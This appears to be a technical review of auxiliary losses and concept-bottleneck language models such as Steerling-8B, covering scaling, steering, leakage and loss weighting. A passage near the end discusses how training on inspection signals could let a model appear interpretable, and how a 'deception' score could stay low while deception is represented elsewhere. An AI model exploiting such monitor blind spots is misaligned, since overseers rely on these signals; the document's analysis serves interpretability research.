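|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 13% | 15% |
| Diffusion | 11% | 15% |

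Next-token loss fell faster with compute in the models trained with concepts than in those trained without them, which is evidence against concepts harming prediction more as compute grows. But Madsen and colleagues point out that part of this difference is an artefact. The concept library is the same size in every model and makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters, which handicaps small models and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The fits also imply that adding concepts lowers the best achievable next-token loss from 1.86 to 1.19 nats, which is hard to believe. The uncertainty range for the lower figure is about 0.5 to 1.6 nats.

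Madsen and colleagues say the study covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets for next-token models with concepts differ by a factor of only 31, or about one and a half orders of magnitude. The range is wider for diffusion models if it includes Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. The diffusion fits predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was 2.72.

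The evidence for next-token models therefore rules out a large, fast-growing loss of performance over the modest range tested. An earlier company study, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), also supports this. It trained next-token models of three sizes with and without a concept module, and tracked their average accuracy on five benchmarks. The accuracy curves with and without the module nearly overlapped, especially for the larger models. The paper calls the loss a "fixed tax".

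### Do larger models become more interpretable?

Madsen and colleagues used four measures of interpretability, and all four improved as compute increased, in both next-token and diffusion models. The last column gives the results for Steerling-8B before instruction tuning.

| Measure | Definition | Trend with more compute | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in predicting which concepts the annotator found in a chunk | Falls | 0.002 |
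| Independence loss | How strongly named and unnamed concepts vary together | Falls | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Share of token scores that comes from named and unnamed concepts | Rises | 88% |
| Concept alignment | A language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens a concept promotes most match its name | Rises | 3.77 |

All the authors work for Guide Labs, which sells interpretable models and offers Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity. The company also chose the measures. Two of them are training losses, and the reconstruction loss pushes up a third, concept contribution. Improvement on these three mainly shows that larger models are better at what they are trained to do. Concept alignment is more informative because none of the four losses directly links a concept to particular words.

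Earlier results from the same company were less favourable. Ismail and colleagues used different measures and found that concept detection stayed about the same as models grew, though the concepts did become more independent of the rest of the representation. Neither study compared its models with ordinary ones interpreted by other means, such as sparse autoencoders, so they can't show which approach makes a model easier to understand.

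A concept loss of 0.002 is small largely because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of them absent from any given chunk. If about eight are present, as in the annotator's test, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same average probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model's release announcement, reports a better figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. AUC is the probability that the model scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it.

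In the "verdict" example, the named concepts contribute 4.1 to the score, the unnamed concept 2.0 and the remainder 0.9, so the concept contribution is 6.1 / 7.0, or 87%. The named concepts alone account for 59%, but the measure doesn't separate them from the unnamed concept. It can also count contributions that have no effect on the probabilities. If the unnamed concept added 2.0 to the score of every token, removing it would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

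Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the finished model only slightly changed its scores on several benchmarks. This is stronger evidence that the concepts carry most of the useful information, though again the result doesn't separate named from unnamed concepts.

For concept alignment, a rating of 3 means that some of a concept's top tokens are relevant but many are off-topic, and 4 means that most are relevant. Steerling-8B's average is a little below 4. Mistral-Small gave the ratings and also wrote the concept names.

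More parameters mainly improved the concept and independence losses, while more training text mainly improved alignment. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore can't optimize every measure at once.

The trends were not reliable enough to predict Steerling-8B's independence loss. A fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16. A second fit, which used model size and amount of text separately and matched the small models better, predicted 0.62. The actual loss was 1.55, better than the first prediction but worse than the second. The loss rose sharply late in pretraining, fell during a later training stage, and reached 2.86 after instruction tuning. Concept contribution and alignment improved slightly over the same period.

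### Steerling-8B against other models

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. It was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. Madsen and colleagues compared its average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics with those of six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

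| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points, or 11%, below the average of the other six models. Its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where the additional training on mathematics raised its score from 14.0 to 44.4. Without that test, both older models would be ahead by 1 to 2 points.

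After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six tests. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek scored 27.9 and 37.4, and those of LLaDA, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 scored between 51.7 and 55.4.

These comparisons can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in compute, data and training method. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses had other causes. Its MMLU score fell during the second half of pretraining, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to a schedule that hid too many tokens. The score recovered when they changed the schedule and the data.

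### Steering with the concepts

A concept vector should also make it possible to control what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues steer Steerling-8B toward a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden states in the later layers. They tested 72 concepts and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2, separately for how clearly it expressed the concept and for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either is low.

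| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the additional training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers steered. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had not been trained with such changes to its hidden states.

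They therefore added two more auxiliary losses for short periods of the additional training, using about 400 million individually labelled tokens. While they injected a concept's vector, one loss trained the module to detect the concept and the other trained the model to produce words typical of it. In a separate 10-billion-token test, these losses raised the combined steering score from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

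Even after this training, steering scored about the same as describing the concept in a prompt. Steering may still be useful when a prompt is impractical or a user might override it, but the results don't show that named concepts give better control overall.

### Concepts without names

The concept loss does not assign meanings to Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts, which make up 75% of the total. Guide Labs interprets them by looking at which tokens each one promotes, then naming it. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) gives examples such as British spelling, typing errors, and the word "you" in six languages. Many of these are properties of wording that a library of topics would miss.

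Most unnamed concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for named ones. A language model rated the two groups as about equally clear and useful, based on their top tokens and the names assigned to them. These results suggest that labelling makes concepts somewhat more coherent. The unnamed concepts, which make up most of Steerling-8B's vocabulary of concepts, still have to be interpreted after training, like the features of a sparse autoencoder, although these concepts are part of the model itself.

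### Fixing one concept in place

A developer who wants to monitor or remove a single concept may not need labels for the whole training set. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose a direction for the concept before training starts. An auxiliary loss then pulls the few labelled examples toward it:

L_anchor = 1 − ẑ · v

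Here ẑ is an example's internal vector and v is the chosen direction, both of length 1. The loss has the same form as the one in *NITP*, but its target never changes. A second loss, which needs no labels, keeps the vectors of different examples from bunching together. In Steerling-8B, by contrast, training determines the direction of each concept.

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on small autoencoders that convert a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five internal numbers and then reconstruct the colour from these. They tied red to the first number, using labels on about 83 of 96,064 training examples, or 0.09%. Removing the red component from the internal vector,

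ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v

raised the average squared error for red from 0 to 0.28, so the network could no longer reproduce it. The errors for lime, cyan, purple and grey stayed at zero.

Permanently removing red was harder. Deleting the connections to and from the first number also removed cyan, which depended on the same number. The researchers solved this by adding losses that pushed all examples away from the first number, while the anchor loss pulled the labelled red ones back. Deletion then raised the error for red to 0.34, about what random colours would give, and left cyan intact.

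These figures come from the networks with the most selective results among 60 training runs for each design. Suppressing red worked consistently across runs, while the selectivity of permanent deletion varied much more.

Fraser and Wielopolski have not tested the method on language. They suggest trying it on models the size of GPT-2, with labels for whole passages. Abstract concepts have vaguer boundaries than colours and may need a larger share of labelled examples. A transformer could also bypass the anchored direction, because its residual connections carry information past individual layers. Anchoring many concepts at once might make the losses conflict and reduce performance.

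## Does the model use the property it has been trained to predict?

A model doesn't necessarily use the property it has been trained to predict. A head or probe may read the property accurately from a hidden state even if the model ignores that information when it writes. In one direct test of a model with auxiliary heads, erasing the directions that encoded the predicted property did no more harm than erasing random directions. A concept bottleneck makes the model use its concept scores, but those scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

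### A property can be readable but unused

Suppose a model's hidden state has only two numbers, a and b. After a positive restaurant review both are 1, and after a negative one both are −1. The auxiliary head predicts the sentiment from a, while the next-token head uses b to choose between "great" and "awful":

P(positive) = σ(3a),  P("great") = σ(4b)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The table starts from a positive review and changes one number at a time.

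| Change | Hidden state (a, b) | P(positive) | P("great") |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 95% | 98% |
| Erase a | (0, 1) | 50% | 98% |
| Copy a from a negative review | (−1, 1) | 5% | 98% |
| Lower a far below its normal range | (−5, 1) | 0% | 98% |
| Erase b | (1, 0) | 95% | 50% |
| Copy b from a negative review | (1, −1) | 95% | 2% |

Changing *a* does not affect the text. A probe would find the sentiment in either number, and a low auxiliary loss would show only that *a* is accurate. Likewise, the probes that Fan and colleagues trained on their metadata models show that topic became easier to read from the models, but not that the models relied on it more.

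The auxiliary loss could still have helped this model. If earlier layers compute the sentiment once and copy it to both a and b, training a also improves the calculation that b depends on. So finding that a model doesn't use the prediction doesn't prove that the auxiliary loss was useless.

### Erasing, swapping and steering

Erasing a feature means replacing it with zero or an average value. If the model's output gets worse, the model was probably using the feature. But removing anything from a hidden state can make the output somewhat worse, so researchers also erase random directions for comparison.

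Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, gave Llama-3.1-8B text wrapped to a fixed width and measured how far the model's line breaks were from the right place. Probes showed that the fifth layer represents the number of characters since the last break. Erasing the three directions that carried most of this count made the errors much larger, while erasing three random directions had little or no effect, which suggests that the model uses the count.

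An erasure that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may have a second copy of the information. Erasing every trace of the property avoids this problem. In the two-number model, erasing both a and b would change the text, which would show that the model uses sentiment, but not that it uses the copy its auxiliary head reads.

Swapping means copying a feature's value from one text into the model's run on another, as Ma and Rui did with rhymes. It is a more specific test than erasing because the output should change in a predictable way. But the model might never produce the mixed hidden state on its own, and Todd and colleagues cite earlier warnings that such swaps can have illusory effects.

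Steering often pushes a feature well beyond its normal range. It shows that the model can respond to the feature, but it is weak evidence of how much the feature contributes when the model processes ordinary text.

Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for trusting an explanation of a model's output. The explanation must predict, within a set tolerance, how much the output will change when someone changes a feature. The change must also be of a kind that appeared in training, since otherwise the result may only show how the model responds to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

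### When the property has its own head

A model does not have to use what a separate head predicts. *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) tests whether it does so anyway, using transformers with about 11 million parameters and two artificial puzzles. In Folding, the model reads a list of folds made in a sheet of paper and the position of a hole punched through the folded sheet, then must name the cells of the unfolded sheet that have holes. In GridShift, it must track marked cells as the rows and columns of a grid shift. Auxiliary heads predict properties of the paper or grid after each step, and a simulator provides exact labels for training them.

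Gokul and Meher preregistered a prediction that the auxiliary losses would separate tracking the puzzle from producing the answer, and would compress the tracking into fewer dimensions. Instead, the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation in the last layer's hidden states rose from 19 to 26. Three other measures rose, and one fell. These figures come from a single training run, but they clearly don't support the prediction. The supervised model's hidden states also remained very similar to the ordinary model's at every layer.

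They had also predicted that the model would need the eight directions from which a probe read the puzzle's state. The intact model solved 88.2% of the puzzles. Erasing the probe's directions did not lower this rate, while erasing eight random directions lowered it by half a percentage point. Erasing the eight directions with the most variation lowered it by 15 points, so the test could detect damage. The test therefore gives no evidence that the model used the copy of the state that the probe found, though the model may have had another.

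Gokul and Meher then edited hidden states to match a different puzzle, hoping the model would give that puzzle's answer. This failed in all 200 attempts. They say they can't tell whether the model doesn't use the edited information or the edits were badly made.

The auxiliary losses did change how the hidden state moves from one step to the next. The last column of the table below gives the average distance it moves, relative to the normal spread of hidden states. The models were trained on puzzles with one to four folds. Rotary position embeddings are a common way to encode how far apart tokens are.

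| Folding model | Accuracy on 5 to 8 folds | Movement per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.1% | 1.18 |
| With rotary position embeddings | 65.1% | 1.36 |
| With auxiliary heads | 2.6% | 0.45 |
| With both | 66.7% | 0.44 |

Gokul and Meher conclude that the auxiliary losses keep the hidden state on a steadier path. The table supports this, but a steadier path doesn't seem to make longer puzzles solvable. Nearly all the improvement comes from the rotary embeddings. The model with only rotary embeddings succeeds on longer puzzles even though its hidden state moves the most, while the model with only auxiliary heads fails on them despite its steadier path.

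The heads may matter more in larger models. In a model with 26 million parameters and a shorter training schedule, adding the heads to rotary embeddings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 62.8%. The heads helped in all five training runs, but it is unclear how.

The abstract of *ORION* attributes the gains to the exact form of the targets, because models trained on scrambled versions did much worse. But those models also lacked rotary embeddings. On GridShift puzzles both longer and larger than those in training, models without these embeddings scored 3.4% with scrambled targets and 3.8% with exact ones. With the embeddings, the model scored 22.4% without an auxiliary loss and 22.5% with one.

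### Training the hidden states directly

Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a loss on its hidden states and none on its output. Their main task used questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with up to 95 months to add. The model answered 36.3% of these correctly.

Earlier work had found that Llama represents the numbers in such questions as positions on several circles. A number v on a circle with period T belongs at the point

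(cos(2πv / T), sin(2πv / T))

In the original model, the hidden states only roughly follow circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. On the circle with period 5, for example, 3 and 8 share a point. Todd and colleagues added a small set of weights to the fourth layer and trained them to move the hidden states at layer 18 toward the ideal positions on these circles for the starting month and the number of months to add.

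| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% |
| Trained on correct answers | 71.9% |
| Trained on the circles | 73.3% |
| Original, with the circle positions copied from the circle-trained model | 37.3% |
| Original, with the 16 most-changed directions copied from the circle-trained model | 68.9% |

The two training methods work about equally well. The table gives the best settings for each, and both averaged 62.8% when the researchers chose settings using only part of the test range. The content of the target matters, since training toward circles in random directions gave 28.4%, and using the right circles with the numbers shuffled gave 10.2%.

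Yet copying the improved circles into the original model had almost no effect. Most of the gain came from changes that the loss didn't directly target. To identify them, Todd and colleagues replaced the model's values along the 16 most-changed directions with averages. Averages over all questions with the same sum gave 60.5% accuracy, while averages over questions with the same number of months to add gave 22.2%. These directions apparently encode the sum, although the loss supervised only the two numbers being added.

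This doesn't prove that the model ignores the circles. Earlier work suggests that Llama computes the sum at around layer 18, where the researchers made the swap, so the clearer versions of the two numbers may have arrived too late to be useful. During training, the changes began at the fourth layer, which gave the model many layers in which to use them.

The line-break task gave a similar result. Training the model's representation of the character count toward an ideal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Training on correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6. Copying only the improved helix into the original model left the error at 12.9, so improving the representation alone helped little, even though the erasure test had shown that the model depends on it.

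These experiments show how an auxiliary loss could improve a model mainly by changing representations other than the one it targets. Adding such a loss to next-token training might have different effects.

### When the prediction goes back into the model

CoCoMix inserts its predictions among the hidden states that later layers take as input, so the predictions can affect the output, but the model may still not use them. When it compresses its predictions into one vector, it gives almost no weight to 5.8% of the concepts. The model learns to predict these concepts, but changing the predictions would have almost no effect on the text, at least through this vector. In that respect, they are real examples of the unused number a.

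For the other concepts, Tack and colleagues give examples of steering. They multiplied a predicted concept by values between −10 and 10 and had the model continue a prompt about the best platform for buying tickets. When they amplified a concept related to web addresses, one continuation included Ticketmaster.com. Amplifying the same feature in GPT-2 also produced web addresses, so the new model apparently learned a concept similar to GPT-2's.

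These examples show that the route can work, but they don't measure how often it does. Measuring that would require steering many concepts on many prompts, counting how often the intended content appears, and comparing the result with steering random concepts. Setting one prediction at a time to zero and measuring the rise in next-token loss would show how much the model relies on each one at its normal strength.

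Inserting the concepts improves perplexity, as described earlier, which shows that the inserted vectors are useful overall. It doesn't show which concepts the model uses, or whether it uses them as their names suggest.

### Concept leakage

In a strict bottleneck, the model computes every prediction from the concept scores alone, so it must use them. The scores may still contain information beyond what their names describe, a problem called concept leakage.

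Suppose a language model has a "sports" concept and gives a score of 0.95 to texts about men's sports and 0.85 to texts about women's sports. Both scores correctly indicate sports, and the concept losses are small (0.05 and 0.16 nats). But the next-token head can use the difference between the scores to choose between "he" and "she". If the two kinds of text are equally common, the score removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the pronoun, while the true label "sports" removes none.

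*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted concept score, C is the true label and Y is what the model has to predict. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

Leakage makes explanations misleading. A user who sees a large contribution from "sports" to the word "he" would not learn that gender was involved. Leakage also makes control less reliable, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out. Turning down "sports" in this example could change the pronouns too.

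Most of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Checking the accuracy of concept scores may not reveal such problems. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that had similar evaluation scores but leaked different amounts of information.

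*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines a bird classifier that represents each concept as a vector and shows users a single score for it. Probes were more accurate at identifying the species from the vectors than from the scores, by 5.3 percentage points in one setting and 16.3 in a harder one. The vectors therefore contained information about the species that users could not see in the scores.

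A model can have low leakage because it doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its answer doesn't depend on the concept scores, so training doesn't lead the model to encode extra information in them. Tests for both leakage and concept use are therefore necessary.

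One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1, which would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. Training the concept predictor separately from the final classifier also helps, because the classifier's loss then can't change the scores. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, note that doing both makes leakage much less likely but considerably reduces accuracy. Their image classifier takes only written captions as input, with class names removed.

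Steerling-8B uses continuous scores and trains everything together, so its named concepts could leak extra information. Its concept loss allows this, because once one token in a labelled chunk has a score near 1, the scores at the other tokens can vary almost freely without increasing that loss, and this variation can help predict the next token. But putting extra information in the named concepts is less useful when the model's unnamed concepts and remainder can carry it openly.

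Madsen and colleagues tried to limit leakage by sometimes using the true labels during training, but they did not directly measure how much information Steerling-8B's scores leak.

### The objection to Steerling-8B

A LessWrong post about Guide Labs' release raised a broader objection. It called the concept loss "an obvious example of The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Such training may teach the model to produce the right signals without changing how it works. The post suggested that Guide Labs' model could look interpretable while the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The author was sceptical, but invited corrections and asked interpretability researchers for their views.

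A model with a separate head could well learn to predict a property without using it. The two-number model behaves as the post describes, since it learns to predict sentiment accurately but the prediction has no effect on the text.

In the design of Madsen and colleagues, each concept's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. A concept that the model predicted but didn't use would contribute nothing, whereas the named and unnamed concepts together supply about 88% of the scores. This is the main reply to the objection that the model may not use the concepts it predicts. It answers the objection in its narrow form, because a concept with a nonzero contribution does affect the token's score.

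But an exact number can be given an inaccurate name. Madsen and colleagues call an explanation causally faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a concept, and semantically faithful if the concept's description is also accurate and the concepts account for enough of the prediction. Leakage can make a causally faithful explanation semantically unfaithful.

For example, when Madsen and colleagues subtracted the contribution of "academic and commercial publishing" to suppress that concept, the scores of words about publishing fell, as intended. But the scores of unrelated words, including "problem" and "breakpoints", rose because the concept had been lowering them. Madsen and colleagues now subtract only the positive contributions, which avoids this side effect. In normal use, however, the concept still lowers the scores of these unrelated words, which a user would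 not expect from its name.

The exact calculation also covers only the last step. It shows that "court proceedings" raised the score of "verdict", but not why the earlier layers activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. Later tokens can also use attention to draw on information from the earlier layers that hasn't passed through the concept module. Removing a concept's contribution to one token therefore doesn't remove the underlying information from the model.

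This matters most for concepts that people might want to monitor, such as deception. The concept loss trains the model to match the annotator's labels, which cover only what the annotator can recognise in a text. If the annotator misses a subtle deception, training pushes the model's "deception" score down for that text, even if the model's other layers represent the deception clearly. The score's contribution to each token would still be exact, but a low score would be poor evidence that the model was being honest.

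## How should such a loss be weighted, and how can its effect be tested fairly?

A single fixed weight λ, tuned as carefully as the learning rate, has usually matched more elaborate ways of balancing two losses. Showing that the auxiliary loss was worth adding is harder. Most studies compare models trained on the same text, which doesn't account for any extra compute the method uses. Some reported gains are also no larger than the difference between two runs that differ only in random seed.

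### How two losses conflict

Each loss has its own gradient for the shared layers. Suppose these layers contain only two adjustable numbers, the next-token gradient is (1, 0), and the auxiliary gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). If the auxiliary loss has weight λ, the combined gradient is (1 − 0.6λ, 0.8λ). For a small training step, the fall in each loss is proportional to the dot product of that loss's gradient with the combined gradient.

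| λ | Combined gradient | Progress on next-token loss | Progress on auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.67 | (0, 1.33) | 0 | 1.07 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 1.6) | −0.2 | 1.4 |

Setting λ to 0.5 cuts progress on the next-token loss from 1 to 0.7, and the update to the shared layers still slightly increases the auxiliary loss. Any λ above about 1.67 makes next-token prediction worse.

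The cosine of the angle between the two gradients, here −0.6, measures how much they conflict. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) interprets −1 as working against the main task, 0 as having no effect on it, and 1 as teaching nothing new. But the cosine describes only one small step. On path-star graphs, ordinary training quickly moves the model toward a shortcut that doesn't find the right path, so an auxiliary loss that slows this movement could still be useful.

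Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, measured the conflict in models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters that predicted three extra tokens. Suppose an extra head gives the word "letter" a probability of 20% two tokens early. When the model reaches that point, its next-token head gives "letter" 60%, and the next word is "letter". Half of the extra head's 80-point error is the gap between its prediction and the model's own later prediction, and the other half is the gap between that later prediction and certainty. The second half is mostly noise, because it depends on which of several plausible words the writer happened to choose.

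This noisy part made up about 80% of the multi-token gradient in the shared layers. Moving the last hidden state a small step along it raised the next-token loss, while a step along the other part lowered it. Teoh's Soft-MTP method removes the noisy part from the updates to the shared layers and extra heads. It lowered the largest model's perplexity from 10.89 to 10.74, about halfway to the 10.57 that ordinary training reached. The method relies on the next-token head later predicting the same target, and that head never predicts a topic or a quality score.

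### Fixed weights and schedules

Values of λ from different studies are not comparable, because some auxiliary losses are in nats and others, such as the one in *NITP*, depend on an angle. The relative size of the auxiliary and next-token gradients matters more. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) averages the loss on short answers separately from the loss on the surrounding text, so that long texts don't dilute the answers' contribution. The same change would strengthen the effect of a topic label at the end of a long document, but it would not make the gradients equal in size, so developers would still have to choose λ for each model.

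Lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 in Teoh's 332-million-parameter models improved next-token prediction but worsened multi-token prediction. A developer who plans to discard the extra heads would therefore prefer a low value, unless a higher one improves benchmark scores in ways the next-token loss doesn't measure.

Fading the loss out is another option. Training with a constant λ settles where the two gradients cancel:

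∇L_next = −λ∇L_aux

If the auxiliary gradient isn't zero at that point, the model could still reduce its next-token loss by dropping the auxiliary one. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with models of 1.3 and 3 billion parameters. The models began by predicting four tokens and dropped one after each quarter of training. At both sizes, this schedule removed about two thirds of the damage that predicting four tokens throughout did to next-token prediction, but ordinary training was still better. In models that read single bytes, the schedule beat ordinary training. The models trained on only 1.7 billion tokens, so the result may not hold for longer runs.

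### Dropping or projecting gradients

Du and colleagues use the cosine to detect when an auxiliary loss is hurting the main one. In the example above, ignoring the auxiliary gradient would restore progress on the next-token loss to 1. They prove that their approach reaches a point where the main loss's gradient is zero, but not that this point is better than the one ordinary training would find. *GTA* (2025) applies a similar rule when fine-tuning language models to classify text. If the gradients from labelled examples and from reinforcement learning conflict, it keeps only the reinforcement learning gradient.

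A method called PCGrad removes only the part of each gradient that opposes the other. Projecting the auxiliary gradient in this way turns (−0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8). With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient becomes (1, 0.4), which restores full progress on the next-token loss. But

(1, 0.4) = 1.3 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.6, 0.8)

so the step has the same direction as one with a λ of 0.5 / 1.3, or 0.38. With two losses, projection always amounts to changing λ from step to step. When the gradients are nearly at right angles, it changes almost nothing, as *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) points out for models that both interpret and generate images.

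This helps explain why such methods did no better than fixed weights in a large comparison, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of each language to trace a curve of the best achievable tradeoffs. PCGrad and four other methods only reached points on that curve. Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep trained at about that speed and was better at both languages.

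Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, likewise found that adding the losses together worked as well as specialised methods, given standard regularisation. Papers on newer methods still report gains. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) reports the best average improvement among 13 methods on one benchmark. But such averages count every task, whereas developers who add an auxiliary loss care only about the main task.

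### Searching for objectives automatically

*AANG* (Dery, Michel and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice of losses and their weights. It generates 24 losses by combining ways of corrupting a text, directions of reading it and things to predict. At each step, it samples some of these losses and gives more weight to those whose gradients align with the gradient of the main task's loss on held-out data.

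They tested it on RoBERTa-base with five small classification datasets. Fine-tuning alone averaged 78.0. Adding all 24 objectives with equal weights raised the average to 81.1, and learning the weights raised it to 82.2, so most of the gain came without learning the weights. The best single objective, masked-word prediction, also averaged 81.1, and its difference from the best combination was not statistically significant on any of the five datasets. The search needs a separate pass through the model for every objective it samples, while fixed weights need only one pass.

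Later work has done more to improve the search for weights than to show that it helps language models. *TapWeight* (Zhang, Somayajula and Xie, 2024) learned weights for three losses while adapting RoBERTa-base to each GLUE test, which raised the average score from 85.6 to 86.2. On one test, this took 3.76 times as long as fine-tuning alone, while using fixed weights took 2.54 times as long. The language experiments don't include the same three losses with fixed weights, so the gain may not come from learning the weights.

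Karpukhin and Savchenko (2026), in *When Losses Align*, reduced the computation needed to learn the weights to about 30% of one training run. On customer and patient records, the results were about as good as with fixed weights chosen through many separate runs. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that also generates the labels and gives each example its own weight.

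All these methods need a main task to optimise for. Developers who pretrain a general-purpose model would have to choose a few benchmarks to stand in for everything the model will do, and the learned loss weights might suit only those benchmarks.

### Which layer to attach the loss to

An auxiliary loss trains only the layers below the point where its head is attached. Attaching the head to the last layer trains the whole network but may do the most harm, because extra information stored there competes for space with what the model needs to predict the next token.

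In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for attaching the loss to an early layer. They split a 400-million-parameter model into four blocks and let no gradient pass between them, so each of the first three blocks learned only from its own prediction head. When the heads predicted only the next token, the final loss was 0.075 nats higher than after ordinary training. Adding a second token to the first block's target reduced this gap to 0.062 nats, but adding it to the targets of all three blocks increased the gap to 0.086. Repeated runs differed by about 0.0025 nats. In an ordinary network, gradients from later layers also train the earlier ones, so where the loss is attached may matter less.

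The best layer probably depends on the target. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2016 finding that models learned to label parts of speech better from a head on the innermost layer than from one on the outermost. Topics may need later layers, which combine more of the text. But Aynetdinov and Akbik found little difference between heads that read the last hidden state directly and heads with their own transformer layer.

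### Equal data, equal parameters or equal compute

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters uses 6 × 10²⁰ operations on 100 billion tokens. Suppose an auxiliary method also trains a helper model of the same size on the same text, then discards it. The losses in this table are invented.

| Training run | Tokens | Operations | Next-token loss |
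|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.40 |
| Auxiliary loss with a helper model | 100 billion | 12 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 |
| Ordinary, trained for longer | 200 billion | 12 × 10²⁰ | 2.34 |

The auxiliary method's loss is 0.03 nats lower than the baseline's at equal data and equal parameters, since all three finished models are the same size. At equal compute, its loss is 0.03 nats higher. Future summary prediction, which roughly doubles training compute, has not been tested against a baseline at equal compute.

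A developer who has run out of good text can't choose the third run. But with the same compute, they could train a model with 2 billion parameters on the original 100 billion tokens, or repeat the text, so the first run is still too weak a baseline.

Even small heads can use a lot of compute. Teoh's three extra heads raised the compute per token by 26% at 1.2 billion parameters. With the same total compute, the ordinary model could have trained on about 40 billion tokens instead of 31.5 billion. Teoh calls Soft-MTP a "free lunch", which is true relative to standard multi-token prediction but not to ordinary training. Much of a head's compute goes to scoring the whole vocabulary, which is a smaller share of the total in larger models. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, one head with its own transformer layer added 26% to training compute at 125 million parameters and 13% at 400 million.

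In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) instead trained models with more parameters on more text. At about 1.5 billion parameters, three versions of multi-token prediction scored lower than the ordinary model on a set of 22 general tests despite training on 12% to 21% more tokens, so a lack of text can't explain the result.

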